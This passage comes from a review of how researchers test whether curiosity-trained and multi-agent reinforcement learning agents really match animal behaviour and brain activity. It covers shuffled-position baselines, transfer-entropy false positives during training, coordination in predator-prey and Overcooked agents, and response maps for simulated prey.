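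The agent cannot have learned to plan these turns 8 seconds ahead, because each training episode lasted only 5 seconds. The researchers suggest that the activity reflects a lasting strategy, such as a tendency to turn left, and they interpret the signal in real flies in a similar way. This explanation seems right for the agent. DIAYN receives the same skill number at every step of a 30-minute session, so a decoder that can identify the skill from the network's activity can infer which way the agent usually turns.

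The number alone doesn't explain the result. CSF also kept one skill for each session, yet it scored close to 50 per cent, as did the untrained network. DIAYN had to learn to behave differently under different skills. But the raw body sense predicted DIAYN's turns almost as well as the network did, so most of the network's information about a coming turn was already present in the fly's posture and movement. Decoding turns within a single skill would show whether the network carries anything more.

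The same problem may affect the score from the fly recordings. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. A program given only the fly's identity could always guess that fly's more frequent direction and score about 61 per cent by the same measure. The researchers pooled the turns of all nine flies, so the decoder was trained and tested on the same flies. If the recordings contain traces of a fly's identity, much of the 66.5 per cent could come from recognising the fly. Testing the decoder on flies it was not trained on would remove this possibility.

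### Nine skills and nine flies

Individual flies differ greatly in how often they turn left or right, and so do DIAYN's skills. Measured as the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns, this bias had a standard deviation of 1.90 across the nine flies, 2.27 across nine DIAYN skills and 0.34 for the untrained network. Kutscher and colleagues propose that a fly's small brain has room for one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that evolution favours a population whose members explore differently.

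The comparison unfairly favours DIAYN because the researchers trained only one network for each reward. DIAYN's nine sessions used nine different skills, while the ICM agent's nine sessions all used the same policy and differed only in chance events, which is like comparing nine flies with one fly tested nine times. The ICM agent turned only right, but another with different starting weights might turn only left, and a population of such agents could vary as much as real flies do. Training nine networks with each reward would make the comparison fair. Brezovec and colleagues also attribute some of the real flies' turning bias to small asymmetries in how they were mounted on the ball, which a theory of exploration should not have to explain.

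In the flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of the region correlates with turning at 0.19, and their sum correlates with forward speed at 0.43. The virtual fly's network has no left and right halves, so the researchers searched among pairs of its ten main patterns of activity for the pair that behaved most similarly. The best pair in DIAYN had correlations of 0.15 with turning and 0.41 with forward speed. Such a search will find some correlation in any network, but in the untrained network it found only 0.02 and 0.11, so training made a difference. The correlation with turning is weak in both the flies and the agent, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation in each.

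### Many motives for one behaviour

Behaviour alone would not have singled out DIAYN. The untrained networks turned left and right about equally often, so their average bias was close to the flies', even though they had not been trained on any reward. The learning-progress agent's turns were easier to predict from its recent movements than the flies' turns were from theirs, but harder to predict from its internal activity. Comparing only averages, or only how predictable the movements were, could have led to the wrong choice of reward.

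The same difficulty arises with people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They measured the variety of situations each player reached, the novelty of the changes the player saw, and the player's empowerment. Among both children and adults, all three rose with progress in exploring the game. A player who explores well will therefore tend to score highly on all three, whichever one the player cares about, if any. Variety rose quickly and levelled off while empowerment kept rising, and this difference in timing is a further clue to what players care about.

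Virtual fish shoaled under four different curiosity rewards, so we cannot tell from the shoaling of real fish which of the four they have, if any. Brain recordings narrow the choice because a theory must fit them too, but many theories remain possible. DIAYN was the best of the 20 rewards tried in the fly study, and 3M-Progress was the best of those tried in the zebrafish study. Neither study tested the other's best reward, and nobody has shown that either reward would work for the other animal.

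Similarities between the wiring of networks and brains are even harder to interpret. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Poli and colleagues, who first tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. They then let recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, choose among 20 cognitive tasks according to similar principles and under brain-like physical constraints. The networks resembled human brains in how their connections developed and in their adult architecture, and they could combine what they had learned in new ways. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity helps to drive the brain's complexity.

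Bownds replies that reproducing some summary properties of brains does not show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* gives another reason for caution. Its networks, laid out with the geometry of a human brain and trained on tasks, also developed brain-like connections and matched brain scans not used in training. To isolate curiosity's contribution, researchers could give two sets of networks the same constraints and tasks, and let only one set choose what to practise.

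### Testing a match by interfering with it

A match with brain recordings can show that a reward is sufficient to produce an animal's behaviour and some of its brain activity, given the body and everything else the researchers supplied. But it can't show that the animal's brain computes that reward, because a quite different mechanism could produce the same rise and fall in activity. A mismatch can count against the reward, at least in the form the researchers tested.

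Interfering with the agent would be a stronger test. Mu and colleagues disrupted astrocytes in zebrafish and found that these cells help the fish to give up. Researchers can do the same kind of experiment far more easily on a network. They could silence the units that best match the astrocytes, see whether the virtual fish keeps swimming, and compare the result with silencing an equal number of other units. If silencing the matched units had no more effect than silencing the others, their resemblance to astrocytes would be only a correlation. If it kept the virtual fish swimming, the agent and the animal would respond to the disruption in the same way, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a similarity between two activity curves.

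## Statistical and causal tests of group behaviour

Researchers can test what a single agent computes by silencing part of its network, but claims about groups need other tests. Agents can end up close together by chance, because they head for the same corner, or because their bodies block one another. Researchers therefore have to check that a pattern is not due to chance, that it depends on the other agents, and that learning produced it.

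### Baselines and shuffled positions

The simplest baseline is a set of agents that pick every action at random. Untrained networks are a better baseline for measuring the effect of learning, because an untrained network usually responds the same way to the same view and may press against a wall for a whole episode. Two untrained fish that end up at the same wall will look like a group, and a comparison with random actions would not reveal the cause.

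Researchers can create surrogate data without new agents by shuffling recordings of the trained agents to destroy the relation they want to test, while keeping as much else as possible. McGraw and colleagues did this with their pairs of virtual fish by matching the first fish's position at each time step with the second fish's position at a random moment in a different episode, then measuring the distances again. After shuffling, the second fish still visits its usual places, but its position no longer depends on where the first fish is.

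In this invented example, two fish swim in a narrow channel, and the numbers are their distances from the left end in body lengths. For simplicity, fish B visits the same four places in the other episode.

| Pair | Fish A | Fish B | Real average distance | Average over all shuffled pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B follows A | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| Both prefer the left wall | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

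The fish at the wall are closer together than the other pair, but shuffling does not change their average distance, so they are close because they prefer the same place.

For each stage of training, McGraw and colleagues made 20 shuffled versions of each of their ten pairs, 200 in all. They drew ten of the 200 at random, averaged their distances, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of those averages that are no larger than the average for the real pairs. More draws would make the p-value more precise but would add no evidence about fish from other tanks.

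The test can still falsely indicate attraction if both fish tend to move in the same way over the course of a trial. If both began each trial in the centre and drifted outwards, they would be in the centre and later near the wall at the same times, even if they ignored each other. Shuffling would break this match and make the real pair look unusually close. The test trials lasted 5,000 steps, so a brief effect at the start would probably matter little. Pairing each fish with its partner's position at the same time step of a different trial would remove the problem, because it preserves the timing of these movements.

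### Agents that are still learning

A shared timetable is a much bigger problem during training, when every agent's behaviour is changing. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often it produces false results. They used transfer entropy, a common measure of one agent's influence on another:

*T* = *I*(*X*ₜ₊₁; *Y*ₜ | *X*ₜ)

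Transfer entropy from agent *Y* to agent *X* is the information that *Y*'s current action carries about *X*'s next action, beyond what *X*'s own current action reveals. A permutation test checks whether a value is significant by shuffling *Y*'s actions, here 200 times, and testing whether the real value is larger than nearly all the values from the shuffled data. When there is no influence, the test should wrongly report some in about 5 per cent of pairs.

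The agents played 12,000 rounds of either a social dilemma or a race in which the payoff depended on how many players arrived together. Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired agents from separate runs. These agents had never met, so neither could have influenced the other. Across 2,000 pairs in each game, the test indicated influence in every pair in the dilemma and 99.95 per cent of pairs in the race.

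The main cause was exploration. The agents' actions were all random at first, and the random share then fell gradually to a floor of 2 per cent. Suppose that two agents in separate runs each cooperate half the time in the first half of training and never in the second. If the first agent cooperates in a given round, that round must be in the first half, so the second agent has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. If the first agent does not cooperate, the chance is only 17 per cent. Shuffling the first agent's actions over the whole run makes both figures 25 per cent, so the real pair looks linked. Shuffling them separately within each half leaves the figures at 50 and 17 per cent, so the test correctly detects no link.

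Several obvious fixes did not eliminate the false positives. The false-positive rate in the dilemma stayed at 100 per cent when each agent had its own exploration schedule, or when the researchers shifted one agent's record in time instead of shuffling it. With exploration held constant, the rate was still 23.5 per cent, because learning itself changes behaviour. The next table shows the false-positive rates for three fixes that worked better.

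| Remedy | Dilemma, one learner per run | Dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Measure influence within each block, and shuffle within blocks | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, the only one of three remedies that kept the rate near or below 5 per cent in the original setups of both games. None of the three worked in the dilemma with four learners.

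A test that rarely detects anything can also have a low false-positive rate, so the researchers added real links by making one agent copy another's previous action in 4 per cent of rounds. In the dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5 per cent of these links, compared with 58 per cent for measuring influence within blocks and 48.5 per cent for discarding the early rounds. The uncorrected test reported influence in every pair, with or without a link. But shuffling within blocks fails if behaviour changes quickly inside a block. In one test on simulated sequences with such changes, its false-positive rate rose to 31.75 per cent.

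Another approach compares many runs at the same round, so it never mixes early and late behaviour. It gave one false result in 30 tests of the dilemma and two in 30 tests of the race. These are too few tests to establish an exact error rate, and each test needed 30 to 50 runs.

McGraw and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of pairs by freezing the networks, but in their ocean scene they measured distances while the fish were still learning. Shuffling those recordings across all of training could make fish that ignored one another look attracted to each other. Most agents in the study by Papadopoulos and Psannis chose between only two actions, and none had a simulated body. But the test failed in the same way when agents could contribute any amount from 0 to 1, flagging 39 of 40 pairs, and when it was applied to simulated coin tosses whose odds drifted over time. The problem should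 therefore affect positions too.

### Ganging up without coordinating

Freezing the agents does not establish whether they work together. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) studied two predators and two prey on a small grid, with limits on speed and sometimes on stamina. The agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for each action in each situation instead of using a neural network. In some teams each agent learned independently, while in others the agents shared one table of values for their joint actions. A predator could catch prey alone, so the game allowed teamwork but did not require it.

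The researchers compared trained predators with random ones that chased the same trained prey, because prey that bunch together could make any two predators look like a team. To count as coordinated, a pair had to catch more prey than its members' separate abilities would predict. It also had to catch prey together, or flank them from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

Suppose two predators that act at random make 2 captures per 100 steps, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 5. Each trained predator adds 3, so two trained predators that hunt independently should make 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Only a rate above 8 suggests that they gain from hunting together.

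Atif and colleagues wrote down their predictions before taking measurements on a five-by-five grid. They tested 24 combinations of learning methods and bodily limits. Trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 combinations, but flanked less often in 21. The pair did better than its separate members in only two combinations, and those gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move. The researchers point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern.

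The two predators showed no coordination on an eight-by-eight grid, but one measure falsely suggested it. Untried actions kept their starting value of zero, and trying an action usually lowered its value, so untried actions often tied for best. One version of the program broke ties by choosing the first action on its list, a move to the right. Both predators therefore tended to move right, which made each one's moves a better predictor of the other's.

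The rule for breaking ties changed which learning method looked better. When independent learners used the first-action rule, their games ended sooner than games between teams with a shared table in five of six settings. When both kinds of learner broke ties at random, the shared-table games ended sooner in five of the six.

All these agents had passed the basic check of outperforming random agents, so Atif and colleagues recommend also measuring how many of the possible situations and joint actions the agents have tried, and using the same tie rule for every method. On the smaller grid, agents had visited nearly every situation many times. On the larger one, they had reached only about half, so most of their moves were still guesses. A tabular study is much more informative about coordination when the agents have explored most of their world. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so the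 tie rule may matter less there, but limited experience could still make the results misleading.

### High reward without cooperation

A team's score can also give a false impression of teamwork. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play games together. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. In a kitchen where each cook could reach everything, training raised the average number of deliveries from 0.2 to 6.8.

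One cook did most of the work. It chose to load onions about 69 per cent of the time and also handled the later stages, while its partner chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. Neither used the counter to hand anything over. When each cook worked alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two.

Those solo results don't quite fit the description of one worker and one idler. If the busy cook did everything, it should have delivered nearly seven soups alone. Its partner may have contributed more than the summary of its choices suggests, or working alone may have disrupted the busy cook's policy. Still, the pair delivered only slightly more than the six soups the two made separately, so there is little evidence that they benefited from working together. The researchers checked this division of work in only one training run.

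In another kitchen, neither cook could finish a soup without the other. The trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries together and none when placed alone, so here the score does show that they cooperated. It doesn't show that they responded to each other, since one cook could put onions on the counter at a steady pace whatever its partner did. Slowing down the partner would test whether the cook adjusts.

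Reward can also make agents look less cooperative than they are. Mao and Perrault also trained seven agents on a version of the apple-gathering game Harvest with six patches. Training raised the average number of apples gathered from about 77 to 98, but it had a larger effect on the patches. Before training, the agents destroyed every patch by about step 200. Afterwards, an average of about 2.5 patches survived to the end at step 400, because most of the agents waited while about two harvested.

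### Messages without listeners

Agents that can send messages may appear to communicate when they do not. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. Most measures they reviewed detected only signalling.

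Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged messages that carried no penalty, and chose an action. With two actions available, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20, as if the agent were announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents, but replaced each message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information was again 0.20, even though the messages could not have helped either agent.

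The link arose because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message. When separate networks produced them, the figure fell to 0.03. In the original agents, changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver's choice in 89 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

Removing the messages after training can make them seem more useful than they were, because a network may fail simply because silence is an unfamiliar input. Lowe and colleagues instead replace one possible message with another and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. This measure is similar to the influence that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward. Success at a task can also mislead. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, describes large networks that memorised their environment and solved the task without using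 the language.

Unfamiliar input is also a problem for agents with bodies. A virtual fish that has never been alone might behave strangely in an empty tank because the view is new, not because it seeks company.

### Removing information and swapping companions

Retraining agents without an ingredient avoids this problem, because they can adapt to its absence. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out why simulated prey form groups. A prey lost a point when a predator touched it, and the predator gained one. The reward also included a small penalty for turning and accelerating, but no term for grouping.

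Prey retrained without information about their neighbours' headings still lined up and moved together, but prey retrained without relative positions did not. The second test removed the positions of other prey and of predators together, so researchers would have to remove each separately to learn whether prey need to see one another or only the predators. Mi and colleagues also fixed the trained prey's acceleration at its maximum, and compact groups still formed, so the prey did not need to adjust it to group.

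Swapping a companion tests whether agents trained together have developed habits that work only with one another. Atif and colleagues replaced trained predators' partners with partners from another training run or with random ones. If a virtual fish stayed just as close to a fish from another tank as to its tank-mate, a habit specific to tank-mates could not explain the attraction, though the fish might still be attracted to anything that moves.

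Researchers can test the direction of influence by using a companion that cannot respond. Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored everything they observed while slowly changing how often they cooperated, so influence could pass only from these agents to the learners. Discarding the early rounds detected this influence in 57.5 per cent of pairs, and shuffling within blocks in 43.2 per cent. Both methods detected influence in the impossible direction in less than 6 per cent. Shuffling within blocks did worse here because it preserves slow changes, which hides any influence they carry. In a fish tank, the equivalent would be a companion that replays a recorded path.

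### Response maps

Mi and colleagues also developed the Agent Response Map, which connects a group's pattern to individual decisions. They pause the simulation and place an extra prey at one point, invisible to the real agents so that it doesn't disturb them. They calculate what the extra prey would observe there, feed this to the trained network and record how sharply the prey would turn. Repeating this at every point gives a map of decisions.

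The maps showed a sudden change in turning along the lines equally far from the two nearest predators. These lines are the edges of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to which predator is nearest. Suppose one predator is at 0 metres and another is at 10 metres. A prey at 3 metres flees to the right and a prey at 7 metres flees to the left, so they meet near 5 metres. They form a group there even if neither is attracted to the other.

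The researchers checked this by holding the predators still, letting them hunt and then holding them still again. The prey settled at an average distance of about 0.05 from the nearest edge, in the simulation's units, compared with about 0.10 for three standard flocking models. They strayed from the edges while the predators moved and returned after the predators stopped. Without predators, the prey lined up but did not draw closer together, which also fits the explanation.

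These prey would probably pass the shuffled-position test. The edges would move as the predators moved, and the prey would follow the edges together. Shuffling would remove this shared timing, so prey that were only avoiding predators would look attracted to one another.

The maps don't completely rule out attraction, because the extra prey's observations include the real prey. Recalculating the maps with the real prey removed from those observations would help test for it. The networks already receive zeros when few neighbours are in range, so this input should not be entirely unlike their usual input.

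In a walled arena, the prey swam in a ring. Mi and colleagues made each prey perceive the nearest predator at the prey's own position, which removed any information about which way to flee. The ring still formed, which suggests that the prey were avoiding the walls. The prey also swam in a ring when there were no predators, which supports the same explanation without relying on such a strange input.

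### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Random movement in the same bodies and room gives the same score | A fixed habit, such as heading for a corner |
| Untrained networks | The network and body produce the pattern before learning | Learning something unrelated to companions |
| Shuffled positions | Agents prefer the same places | A shared timetable or a moving event that affects them all |
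| Shuffling within blocks of time | Slow changes during training create a false link | Changes faster than the blocks |
| Testing each agent alone | Each agent can do the whole task without help | Fixed routines that fit together without any response |
| Random messages throughout training | Useful messages are needed for the sender's signals to match its actions | Another reason for the match, such as shared network layers |
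| Rearing agents alone | The reward, body and room are enough without social experience | Attraction to anything that moves |
| Swapping companions | Agents rely on habits shared only with their usual partners | Attraction to anything that moves |
| Retraining without one kind of information | The agents need that information to develop the behaviour | Different routes to the same behaviour |
| Response map | A supposed attraction that is absent from individual decisions | How the network computes those decisions, and why it learned them |

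Several of these checks would require no further training of the virtual fish. For example, researchers could build a response map by moving one neighbour systematically across a fish's field of view, then adding a second. The map would show whether the fish turns towards the nearer neighbour or chooses between them at random.
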